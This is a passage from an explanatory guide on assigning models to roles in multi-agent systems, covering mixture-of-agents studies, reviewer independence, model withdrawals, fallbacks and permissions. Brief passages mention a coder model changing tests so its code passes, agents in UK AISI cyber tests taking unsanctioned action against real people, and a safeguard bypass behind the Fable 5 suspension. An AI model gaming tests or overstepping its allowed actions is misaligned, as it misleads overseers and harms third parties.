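Mixing models can also make the answers worse. In a design called Mixture-of-Agents, several models answer a question and another model, the aggregator, writes a final answer from all of theirs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, reported that a mixture of open-weight models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. (AlpacaEval has a model judge how often one system's answers are better than another's.)

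Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the mixing was responsible. They kept the design but took all six answers from the best of the six models, which gives a slightly different answer each time. This scored 65.7%, compared with 59.1% for a mixture of all six models. Individually, the models had scored between 25.4% and 53.1%, so the mixture gave the aggregator several much weaker answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues had also tried a single-model version and got a different result. Li and colleagues suspect that Wang and colleagues had used a weaker model.

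Li and colleagues tested over 70 mixtures of models on general knowledge, code and mathematics. More diverse answers improved the result, but a typical increase in the quality of the answers improved it 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as a typical increase in their diversity.

Another test was designed to favour mixing models. It shuffled together questions from all three subjects and included one specialist model for each subject. The best mixture scored 60.04%, compared with 59.69% for six answers from the best all-round model. Sending each question to the right specialist, and taking all six answers from it, scored 62.73%. A builder who can tell what kind of question has come in should send it to the model that specialises in that kind.

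Teng and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their selected teams beat three answers from the best single model, which scored 71.94%. The explanation may be that mixing models from the same pool can help or hurt, depending on which ones are chosen. When the system averaged the models' probabilities, three models chosen at random scored 69.97%, worse than the best model alone, while three chosen for accuracy scored 74.79%.

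Copies of one model should work better than a mixture when that model is clearly the best at the task and its mistakes vary between attempts. Copies can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, such as treating the yen as having hundredths. Mixing models should help more when they are about equally good and fail on different cases. Another of Li and colleagues' tests started with a system that combined 30 answers from one model. Adding a different model of similar accuracy raised the result by about 2%, and adding one that was 5% less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5%.

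The builder should also collect each agent's answer before the agents read one another's. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss and write research proposals. Going from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3 (calculated from their ratios). Groups led by a senior expert produced proposals that were more alike than those from groups of juniors. Discussion may do less harm on questions with a right answer, since debate did about as well as voting in Yang and colleagues' tests. But the payment firm loses nothing by having its reviewer and tester write down their findings separately before discussing them.

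### What each role demands

The payment firm's agents mostly do different work, so the firm needs to know what each job requires.

Besides assigning tasks, a planner may have to settle conflicts between other agents' results (*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, 2026). *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes a planner that uses the workers' feedback to revise its plan until the work is done. Such a planner has to notice what a request leaves out, write tasks that another model can follow, and recognise when its plan has failed. In the yen example, a good planner would have asked about the Kuwaiti dinar.

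A worker, such as the coder, carries out the plan. It makes most of the tool calls, so it needs to work reliably through dozens of steps and recover when one fails. When the result is wrong, the builder has to find out which model caused the error. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that departs from a sound plan and one that follows a bad plan. A better coder helps with the first problem but may only complete a bad plan more efficiently.

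The planner and the coder also have to be able to use each other's output. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found that on some tasks a strong model paired with a weak one did worse than two weak models. They think the weak model ignored or misread the strong one's long reasoning. A firm that plans with an expensive model and codes with a cheap one should therefore test the two together.

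A reviewer has to find faults without objecting to good work, so the share of faults it catches is not enough to judge it by. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the reviewer catches 80% of those but also objects to 15% of the good changes. It raises 80 correct objections and 135 mistaken ones, so almost two-thirds of its objections are wrong. The coder may break working code in response, and people may stop reading the objections.

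A judge chooses between finished answers. The payment firm has no judge, but it would need one if two coders each proposed a fix. A judge's choice can depend on things other than quality, including the order in which it sees the answers. The builder can test for an order effect by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

### Testing candidates on the builder's own work

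Public rankings usually give a model one score, which is a poor guide to how well it would do in a particular role. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.1 as planners and as executors (their word for workers) in all 16 combinations. They used five kinds of task, including tool use, finance and repairing real software.

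To test whether mixing was worth the money, researchers compared each mixed team with single-model teams of its two models, splitting tasks between them to match the mixed team's cost. If one single-model team costs 10 cents a task and is right 40% of the time, and the other costs 30 cents and is right 60% of the time, splitting tasks evenly between them costs 20 cents a task and gives 50% accuracy. A mixed team that costs 20 cents therefore has to beat 50%. On software repair, GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax-M2.7 as executor beat this standard by 44 percentage points. With the roles reversed, they fell 8.1 points short of it. On financial questions, the four models were about equally good, and no mixed team gained much.

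A builder with a limited budget can also work out which role most needs a better model. Jiang and colleagues run a weak and a strong model in both roles, which gives four teams. These are their figures for financial questions, with a 4-billion-parameter and a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5:

| Planner | Executor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 28.7% |
| Large | Small | 20.0% |
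| Small | Large | 60.0% |
| Large | Large | 57.3% |

Replacing the small planner with the large one lowers accuracy by 8.7 points when the executor is small and by 2.7 when it is large, an average of 5.7. Replacing the small executor with the large one raises accuracy by 31.3 points when the planner is small and by 37.3 when it is large, an average of 34.3. Each average is called a Shapley value. Here the builder should pay for the large executor and keep the small planner. On software repair with the same two models, the large planner added about 20 points and the large executor added nothing. With stronger, rented models, the choice of model mattered in both roles.

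A model's cost depends on its role as well as its price. Executors typically cost six times as much per task as planners because they read so much, mainly the results of their own tool calls. For a rented model, the cost of a task is the number of input tokens times their price, plus the number of output tokens times theirs. For a model the firm runs on its own machines, it is the cost of the machines divided by the number of tasks they complete. Two graphics processors at $1.87 an hour each, the rate Jiang and colleagues used, cost $37.40 for ten hours. That is about 9 cents a task if Model A completes 400 tasks in that time, and 94 cents if it completes 40.

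The payment firm has three models and five roles, which makes 243 possible assignments. It can't test them all properly, but it can do the following:

1. Collect finished requests from its own records, including some that went wrong, and keep a part of them back for the end.
2. Test each model in each role separately, which takes 15 trials, with the other roles held fixed. For the coder, count the changes that pass tests it has not seen. For the reviewer, count both the faults it catches and the good changes it objects to.
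3. Record the cost and time per finished task, including failed attempts. A cheap model that needs three tries may cost more than an expensive one.
4. Put together the two or three most promising teams and run them on the requests kept back, because models that do well separately may not work well together.

The instructions need testing too, since wording that suits one model may not suit another. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the instructions and the choice of model together. It compares the resulting mixed team with five single-model teams on quality and cost. If the firm wrote its coder's instructions while using B, it should rewrite them for C before comparing the two models.

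Speed matters more in some roles than in others. The coder can spend ten minutes on the yen refunds without harm, but a slow planner delays every request behind it. Any review that must wait for the coder adds its own time to the total.

### Should the reviewer come from another family?

Judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, as the previous section described, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different model family. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. One model answered a multiple-choice question and explained its reasoning. A second model, the auditor, read the question, reasoning and answer, then gave the final answer.

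Each question came with a misleading cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The cue was either a claim that most people had chosen that answer (bandwagon), that experts recommended it (authority), or that the user believed it (sycophancy), or an irrelevant remark that mentioned it (distraction). Nobody warned the auditor about the cue. The table shows the share of correct final answers over 200 questions for each cue.

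| Who answered | Bandwagon | Authority | Distraction | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B alone | 0.830 | 0.665 | 0.955 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, then Qwen2.5-72B | 0.835 | 0.740 | 0.927 | 0.725 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GPT-4o | 0.887 | 0.828 | 0.940 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, then GLM-5 | 0.575 | 0.715 | 0.930 | 0.890 |

With the authority cue, the large Qwen model was right more often when it audited a smaller Qwen model (0.740) than when it answered alone (0.665). GPT-4o, from a different family, did better than this same-family pair on three of the four cues. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the same-family pair started from a much weaker model. Wang, Lou and colleagues didn't test the case a firm would most like to know about, a Qwen auditor checking the large Qwen model's own answers.

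The best auditor depended on the cue. GPT-4o was the best of the five outside auditors on bandwagon, authority and distraction cues, but on sycophancy it did slightly worse than no audit. GLM-5 raised accuracy on sycophancy from 0.655 to 0.890. Choosing the auditor by cue gave an accuracy of 0.884 on a separate half of the questions, compared with 0.824 when GPT-4o audited every cue and 0.805 with no audit. A firm could do this only if it knew in advance which cue it was facing. With 200 questions per cue, differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance.

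Auditors from another model family did not always help. On questions with the bandwagon cue, four of the five outside auditors made the results worse than no audit. Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of these questions correctly on its own, but only 40.0% when it audited Qwen's answers. It is strange that the pair did worse than either model alone, and someone should repeat the test before relying on it. Still, the result fits the discussions Chen and colleagues studied, in which agents that read one another's work became more alike.

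Kimi did much better on a task closer to code review. Qwen2.5-72B had to pick the better answer in each of 50 pairs of Python answers, while a user favoured the wrong one. It chose correctly 32% of the time alone, 74% with GPT-4o as auditor and 82% with Kimi as auditor. A firm that had chosen its reviewer by the bandwagon results would have rejected Kimi, the best auditor for this task.

For the payment firm, a misleading cue might be a note from the coder such as "the payments team has already approved this approach". The reviewer should probably see the original complaint and the changed code, and record a verdict, before it reads any explanation from the coder. *Chain-of-Models* didn't test that order, so the firm should plant its own faults and try both orders.

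A reviewer from another family also has to be good enough at the job. On a test of general tool use, Jiang and colleagues added a third agent that checked the plan before the executor began. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 83.8% when GPT-5.4, the better planner, checked GLM-5.1's plans, but fell from 80.4% to 75.3% when GLM-5.1 checked GPT-5.4's plans. The team that scored 83.8% used models from three different developers, but the same three models with the roles assigned differently did worse than two of them without a checker.

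### Products that mix developers' models

Some companies already sell products that work this way. When Perplexity launched its agent product Computer in February 2026, it said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the central reasoning and that it used other developers' models for particular kinds of work, including Google's Gemini for research and xAI's Grok for quick, light tasks. Perplexity itself assigns the models to these roles and can change them as new models come out.

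Microsoft leaves more of the choice to its customers. In September 2025 it added Anthropic's Claude models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, which had relied on OpenAI's models. Users could choose Claude for the Researcher agent, and companies could choose a model for each agent they built in Copilot Studio. An administrator had to allow Anthropic's models before anyone in the organisation could use them, and Microsoft told customers that those models ran outside the environments it managed. This approval step lets a company decide which suppliers receive its data before teams choose models for quality.

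The payment firm may accept a model in one role and refuse it in another, so it needs finer control than an organisation-wide switch. It can keep a list of permitted models for each role in its gateway.

### The payment firm's choice

Suppose the firm has run its trials, and they confirm that C writes the best code. It makes these assignments:

| Role | Model | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | B | Writes the clearest tasks, and its supplier has a long record |
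| Coder | C | Best coder of the three |
| Reviewer | B | Shares few of C's errors |
| Tester | A | Differs from both the coder and the reviewer, and is cheap to run often |
| Release agent | A | Follows a fixed routine, and changes only when the firm changes it |

A and B were equally accurate in the invented trial of 100 past changes, but B and C were both wrong on only 4 changes, while A and C were both wrong on 10. B is therefore the better reviewer for C's code. C was slightly more accurate than B, but if it reviewed its own code, it would tend to repeat the mistakes it made when writing it.

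With three models in five roles, some roles have to share a model. B both plans and reviews, so if it misreads a complaint when planning, it may misread the finished change in the same way. The firm therefore gives the tester, A, the shop's original complaint as well as the planner's version. In the yen case, A would see that refunds were a hundred times too large and could write a test from that, even if B had misread the complaint.

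Model A is a weaker choice for tester than the table suggests, because it shares more of C's errors than B does. But if B were both reviewer and tester, it could miss the same fault in both checks. The firm can run the planted-fault trial from the previous section under both arrangements and keep the better one.

B is also a worse coder than C, so some of its objections will be wrong, and C might damage good code to satisfy them. Jiang and colleagues told their checking agent to approve a plan unless it found a concrete defect. The payment firm similarly requires B to name the faulty line and give an input that would produce a wrong result. A turns that input into a test. If the test fails, the change goes back to C, and if it passes, a person reads B's objection and decides.

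## Keeping a system running when a model is withdrawn

The payment firm's choice of models works only while all three are available. A supplier can have an outage, retire a model, end a contract or obey a government order. In 2026, customers lost a model without notice in one case and had nearly eleven weeks' notice in another, where the cutoff never happened.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

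Late in the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government export control directive to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

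National Law Review (2026) called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular AI model for national security reasons. Anthropic didn't try to separate its customers by nationality, so even firms with only American staff lost access to Fable 5. As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned about a way to bypass the model's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, but Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. Customers could not have predicted the withdrawal by testing the model, even for months.

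The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that a group of US organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5 under a separate approval. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* gives the 1 July date for the platforms that Anthropic controls, so customers who rented the model through another company may have regained access on a different date.

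A firm that used Fable 5 for its coding agent could have moved to Claude Opus 4.8 under the same contract. RANE (2026) reported that after Fable 5 returned, it would fall back to Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, so a firm that switched straight back might still have had Opus 4.8 doing part of the work. That would have been a reason to test Fable 5 again before switching.

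### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets developers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which also owns the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that the company would stop supplying models to the tool. It proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

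OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Its agreement with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) adds a commercial motive, since OpenAI sells a rival coding tool, Codex. IDC also mentions that Anthropic had earlier restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf. A builder can therefore lose a model because of who buys a company, even if all bills are paid and the model works well.

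On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without giving a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the deal included stronger protections on how the models and their outputs could be used, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The cutoff never happened, but users who relied on those models in September could not have counted on a reversal.

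Another model from the same supplier would have covered the loss of Fable 5. But OpenAI planned to withdraw all its models from Cursor, so Cursor needed other suppliers, which it had. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). Within hours of the notice, Anthropic said it planned to add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*).

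Cursor's customers faced a smaller loss, since OpenAI would still have sold them the same models directly. They could have entered their own API key, a code that identifies a paying customer to the supplier. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists autocomplete, background agents and automations among the features where the key wouldn't have worked. A developer who typed requests into the chat window would have kept most of what they used, but a firm that ran unattended agents through Cursor would have had to rebuild them elsewhere.

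A vendor between the builder and the model can also fail. Los Angeles's school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. By July, the company that built it, AllHere Education, had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was offline. IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* uses this case to argue that buyers should check whether a vendor can stay in business as well as whether it is secure. A second model would not have kept Ed running, because the district had bought the whole product from AllHere.

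### Retirement dates

Suppliers also retire old models on a schedule. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o3 and several related models on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warned that requests to these models would then return an error and would not move automatically to a newer model.

Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). This keeps the builder's software working, but the answers, speed and cost change, and an agent may run for weeks on a model the builder has never tested.

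Suppliers retire fallback models too. Anthropic had set a tentative retirement date of 30 November for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a builder had chosen GPT-5 in late 2025, with Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as fallbacks. All three had retirement or rerouting dates within twelve days of one another. The builder would have had to replace all three at about the same time, even though using three suppliers had looked safe.

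The payment firm's own copy of A has no retirement date, but the firm has to maintain the machines it runs on, and A will fall further behind newer models each year.

### How a gateway replaces a model

The payment firm needs four things in place before it loses a model:

- **A common request format.** The agents write every request in the gateway's format, so the firm can switch the coder from C to B without rewriting the coder's software.
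- **A fallback list for each role.** The coder's list might be C, then B, then a human programmer. The release agent's might be A, then a person. A list can end with "stop and call someone", which is better than letting an unsuitable model release payment software.
- **Saved task state.** After each step, the firm's software records the original complaint, the task, the changed files, the test results and the actions already taken.
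- **A test suite.** Each fallback has to pass it in that role before it goes on the list. The past requests and planted faults from the firm's earlier trials can serve here. The firm repeats the tests whenever a model, its instructions or its tools change.

Now suppose that C stops responding while the coder is halfway through the yen refund fix. With invented time limits, the switch could work like this:

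1. The gateway gets no answer from C within 60 seconds. It tries twice more, with a longer pause each time, because many faults pass quickly.
2. It reads any error message. "Too many requests" means that it should slow down. "No such model" means that trying again is useless. If C's service rejects the request itself as badly formed, B would probably reject it too, and the firm has to fix its own software.
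3. After several failures in a row, the gateway marks C as unavailable and stops sending it work. It then runs a health check, which is a small test request every minute. The test should ask for a tool call as well as text, because a service can return good text while its tool calls fail.
4. The gateway takes the next model on the coder's list, B. It checks that B is healthy and that the firm's usage limit with B's supplier leaves room for the extra work.
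5. The firm's software gives B the saved task state, and B continues from the last completed step.
6. When C has passed its health checks for half an hour, the gateway starts sending it new tasks. B finishes the tasks it has begun, so that work doesn't bounce between the two.

If C is withdrawn permanently, the last step never happens, and the firm has to find a new model to add after B on the list.

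The fifth step can go wrong if the saved state is incomplete. For example, the yen fix might include a one-off script that takes back money the shops were overpaid. The release agent requests the script and the firm's software runs it, but the connection to the model fails before the result arrives. The replacement model has no result, so it requests the script again, and the firm takes the money twice. To prevent this, the software assigns the script a unique number before running it and records when it has finished. If the script is requested again under the same number, the software returns the earlier result. The number must be tied to the step in the task, because the new model's tool call will look like a new request.

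Sahil Agarwal, who runs the AI security company Enkrypt AI, said in IT Brew's article on vendor failure that customers of a failed AI company should ideally be able to "switch in a matter of seconds". A gateway can redirect requests that fast, but getting the new model to do the work properly takes days or weeks of preparation.

Some of that preparation goes out of date as keys expire, spending limits run out, and people change the tools without testing them on the fallback. The firm can catch many of these problems by giving B a few ordinary coding tasks every week while C is still available. In the same article, Estela Lauricella-Thota of the consulting company Cognizant recommends deciding which workflows are critical, writing a continuity plan for them, and testing the plan.

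### What doesn't transfer

A common request format hides the differences between interfaces, but settings differ even between models from the same supplier. GPT-5 accepted "minimal" as a setting for how much reasoning to do. TecAdmin points out that OpenAI's suggested replacements for the smaller GPT-5 models don't list that value, while GPT-6.2 Sol, the replacement for GPT-5 itself, rejects "none". Any version of GPT-5 that a builder has trained further on its own examples shuts down on the same day as GPT-5, and the builder has to repeat the training on another model.

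Instructions are harder to move because they accumulate corrections for one model's habits. Suppose C used to change tests to make its code pass, and the firm added three paragraphs forbidding it. B, which never had that habit, may apply the ban so strictly that it leaves a test unchanged even when the test is wrong. The test in the yen case, for example, would be wrong if the tester had expected the faulty amount.

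Models also differ in how they call tools. C might request one file at a time and B twenty at once, which could exceed a limit the firm set with C in mind. The gateway can translate both models' calls into the same format, but it can't make B call tools in the same order as C. The test suite should therefore run whole tasks with the real tools, because separate questions would not reveal these differences.

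A withdrawal can also mean rebuilding integrations, the connections that a product builds around a model. IDC observed that customers could not have reproduced Cursor's managed model selection, billing and routing by using their own keys. The payment firm would face the same work if C's supplier also stored the coder's files or ran its tests. The firm has less to rebuild because it keeps those functions on its own machines.

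Access rules and promises to customers can rule out a fallback that passes every technical test. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to accept 30-day data retention. A firm that had promised its clients that no supplier would keep their data couldn't have used Fable 5 as a fallback, even if it already used other Claude models. National Law Review advises companies to check customer commitments, data restrictions and industry rules before moving work to another model. An automatic fallback needs this check more than a manual one, because it could send an employee's request to a model that the employee may not legally use. National Law Review also recommends searching for old names, aliases and fallback settings that still point to a suspended model, and recording when access ended and what replaced the model.

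Replacing a model can change the cost of a task by more than the price list suggests. Suppose a coding task uses 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens over many requests. At the prices TecAdmin lists, ignoring discounts for repeated input, the task would cost $1.75 with GPT-5 and $2.50 with GPT-6.2 Sol. It would cost $0.35 with GPT-5 mini and $1.25 with the suggested replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, which is more than three times as much. A rise in the input price most affects agents that read a lot, such as coding agents. TecAdmin suggests that users of GPT-5 mini first try the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, which would cost $0.125 for the same task.

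### How much downtime a second supplier removes

If a supplier's service is up 99.5% of the time, it is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If two such suppliers fail independently, both are down at the same time 0.5% × 0.5% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

That assumes the two suppliers never fail for the same reason. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime comes from causes that take out both, those shared causes account for 4.4 hours a year. Their other outages overlap by chance for about 11 minutes, which brings the total to about 4.6 hours. If all requests pass through one gateway that is up 99.9% of the time, the gateway adds nearly 9 hours.

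| Arrangement | Expected downtime in a year |
|---|---|
| One supplier | 43.8 hours |
| Two suppliers, independent | 13 minutes |
| Two suppliers, a tenth of downtime shared | 4.6 hours |
| The same two behind one gateway | 13.3 hours |

All the percentages are invented, but the calculation shows where spending more would help. A third supplier that shares the same common failures would remove only the 11 minutes of chance overlap. A second copy of the gateway could remove most of the 9 hours, if one bad setting doesn't break both copies. Model A would help more than another rented model, because many faults that stop B and C together wouldn't affect the firm's own machines. Even if A were up only 99% of the time, all three would be down together for about 3 minutes a year, if A's failures were independent of the others'. A writes worse code than C, so code quality would drop while A was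 filling in.

Switching also takes time. If the 44 hours consist of 40 separate outages and the gateway takes two minutes to detect each one, the firm loses 80 minutes a year to detection alone, about six times the 13 minutes in the table.

Shared causes of failure are easy to miss when suppliers have different names. Agarwal used CrowdStrike as an example of how far one company's fault can spread. The security company's faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. Two AI suppliers can depend on the same security software, network or data centre operator. Clubic, citing TechCrunch, wrote that Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data centres and that SpaceX might like OpenAI as a customer too. If OpenAI became one, a fault at SpaceX could affect both AI suppliers. Customers can also cause a shared failure if everyone who loses one supplier moves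 to the same alternative and overloads it.

A government can also restrict models from more than one provider at the same time. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, while the restrictions on Fable 5 were in the news, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A firm that had planned to replace Fable 5 with GPT-5.6 might have been unable to use either. An older model or an open-weight one would have been a safer backup.

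The arithmetic also leaves out long withdrawals. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 440 hours, which equals ten years of ordinary outages at 99.5% uptime. Operators can't predict an event like that from a supplier's uptime figures.

The gateway adds a security risk because it holds the firm's keys for every supplier and handles every request and response. An intruder who took control of it could read the source code, spend the firm's money through all its supplier accounts, or alter a tool call on its way back from the model. The firm can reduce the damage by giving each key a spending limit and by checking tool calls in separate software, so that the gateway alone can't approve an action.

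Renting a gateway makes the system depend on one more company that may be sold, and a new owner can affect access to models, as Cursor's customers found. The Information reported that OpenRouter, which helps customers switch between models and combines their bills, had been in talks to sell itself and had attracted nine potential buyers.

### Permissions after a switch

A fallback should receive the permissions its own trust level allows, regardless of what the model it replaces could do. (A trust level is the builder's grade for a model, based on the available evidence.) A firm can break this rule without noticing if it attaches permissions only to roles. Suppose the planner's role includes access to the complaints database. When B's service fails and the gateway makes C the planner, C can read the database, even though nobody at the firm decided to allow this.

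The loss of C is the easier case. The firm has little evidence about C, so C writes code in a separate copy of the files and can't reach customer records or live systems. When C is withdrawn, B takes over as coder. The firm trusts B more and might let it read some payment records in another role, but the coder doesn't need them. B therefore gets the same access C had, following the principle of least privilege, under which an agent receives only the access its present task needs.

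B is also the reviewer, so if the gateway changes only the coder, B will review its own code. The firm has to move the review to A, but A is already the tester, so both checks would then depend on A. Until it has a third suitable model again, the firm could require a person to approve every change to the refund code. It should also go back to its trial of 100 past changes and count how often A and B were wrong together. The firm needs that number now that A checks B's code, though it hardly mattered while C was the coder.

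Losing B is harder because C might be the best remaining planner, but the planner reads complaints, and some contain shoppers' names and payment details. The firm can remove those details before C receives a complaint, or it can use A, which writes tasks less clearly but keeps the data on the firm's own machines. If it uses C, the firm also needs to remove those details from the saved task state, since a plan that B left half finished may quote a complaint in full.

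In practice, the firm looks up permissions by role and model together. "Planner on B" and "planner on C" are separate entries, and a pair with no entry gets no access. The software that checks tool calls also has to know which model produced each one. It should take the name from the supplier's response, because the model in the request may not be the one that answered. Google's rerouting of old Gemini models and Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 could both cause a mismatch. Even then, the firm is relying on the supplier to report the name correctly. (How the firm enforces the limits themselves is a matter for a later section.)

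The less access the agents have to begin with, the less a switch can pass on by mistake. For example, if B never had the password to the live payment system, C can't inherit it. In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, head of information security at the password manager Dashlane, recommended building systems with replaceable models, isolated environments and least privilege. She also said that encryption keys, passwords and API tokens should never reach an AI.

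The firm should settle these permissions before an outage. When the usual model is down and shops are waiting for refunds, somebody will be tempted to give the replacement full access and decide on its limits later.

### When a second supplier isn't worth the cost

For many systems, all this preparation costs more than the outages do. If a second supplier takes 15 days of an engineer's time a year at $800 a day, plus $3,000 for test runs, the total is $15,000. In the table above, two suppliers behind one gateway have 30.5 fewer hours of downtime than one supplier used directly. The second supplier therefore pays for itself only if an hour without the model costs more than about $490.

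Long withdrawals lower that threshold. If there is a 5% chance each year of losing the model for 440 hours, the second supplier saves another 22 hours a year on average, and the threshold falls to about $290. The 5% is a guess, as no supplier has sold these models long enough for anyone to estimate it well. An average also understates the harm of one long interruption. A shop may put up with 440 separate one-hour delays over ten years but leave after a week without refunds.

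The objection holds for systems whose work can wait or that people can do by hand for a while, such as an agent that summarises internal reports. It mostly holds for the payment firm's coder too, because if C is down for an afternoon, most changes can wait until the next day and a human programmer can handle an urgent one. A builder in this position can choose a cheaper reserve, such as a second model from the same supplier. This needs no new contract and would have covered the Fable 5 suspension, though not a cutoff like the one OpenAI announced for Cursor. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint Security, also speaking to IT Brew, suggested that a company might combine frontier models with older and open-weight ones.

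It fails for systems that have to act immediately. If the firm's agents approved refunds while shoppers waited, an hour's outage could easily cost thousands of dollars. Some financial firms also have less freedom to decide, because regulators have rules about relying on a single supplier.

The payment firm already rents B for planning and reviewing. It took on this second supplier so that its reviewer wouldn't share the coder's mistakes, and it has already paid for the contract, the security checks and the connection to the gateway, which make up most of the cost. To make B the coder's fallback as well, the firm only has to adapt the coder's instructions and test B in that role. This might take three or four days a year, which is at most $3,200 at $800 a day.

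## What a buyer can find out about a closed model

The payment firm has treated B as more trustworthy than C because B's supplier has a longer record. If the firm bases permissions on that judgement, it needs to know what the record covers. A supplier can run a reliable service for years without telling customers what data it trained the model on or when it last changed the model.

### What the supplier keeps back

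Buyers of closed models usually can't see the following:

| Hidden from the buyer | Risk this leaves open | Substitute evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A fault or planted behaviour that appears only in rare cases | Outside evaluations, the buyer's own tests |
| Training data | Gaps in unusual cases, or high scores on questions the model has already seen | System card, tests on unpublished material |
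| Full reasoning text | An acceptable action taken for a bad reason, which may lead to a bad action next time | Records of tool calls, explanations that someone can check against the code |
| Changes after release | New behaviour in a model that the buyer has already approved | Contract terms on versions and notice, repeated tests |
| Internal incidents | Faults that the supplier knows about and its customers don't | Incident history, a contractual duty to report |

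A system card is a developer's description of a model and the tests the developer ran on it. It is often the most detailed evidence available, but the developer chose the tests and may not have explained how it ran them. The payment firm's own past code changes make a better coding test, because no developer could have trained on them before the firm shared them. Once the firm tests C on them, though, C's supplier has a copy. The contract should forbid the supplier from training on the firm's requests, and the firm should still hold back some test cases.

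Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a supplier may return only a summary of that reasoning, or none of it. The firm can ask B to explain an objection to a piece of code, but B writes that explanation afterwards, and it may not match the reasoning that produced the objection. The explanation is useful only as far as someone can check it, for example by running the input that supposedly makes the code fail.

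A contract can specify a dated version of the model and require the supplier to give notice before changing it and to report incidents. If the supplier breaks these terms, the buyer has a legal claim but still has to discover the breach.

Incident history is hard to interpret because suppliers largely decide what to publish. *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways. In another case, an outside evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found the problem. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven leading models, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Almost all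 of this behaviour came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since advised developers to tell affected parties, the government and the public about such incidents, but all ten practices in their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) are voluntary. A supplier with no published incidents may therefore have had none or may not have disclosed them. The payment firm can learn more from how a supplier handled a known incident: who found it, how soon customers heard, and what the supplier changed.

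### How much developers disclose

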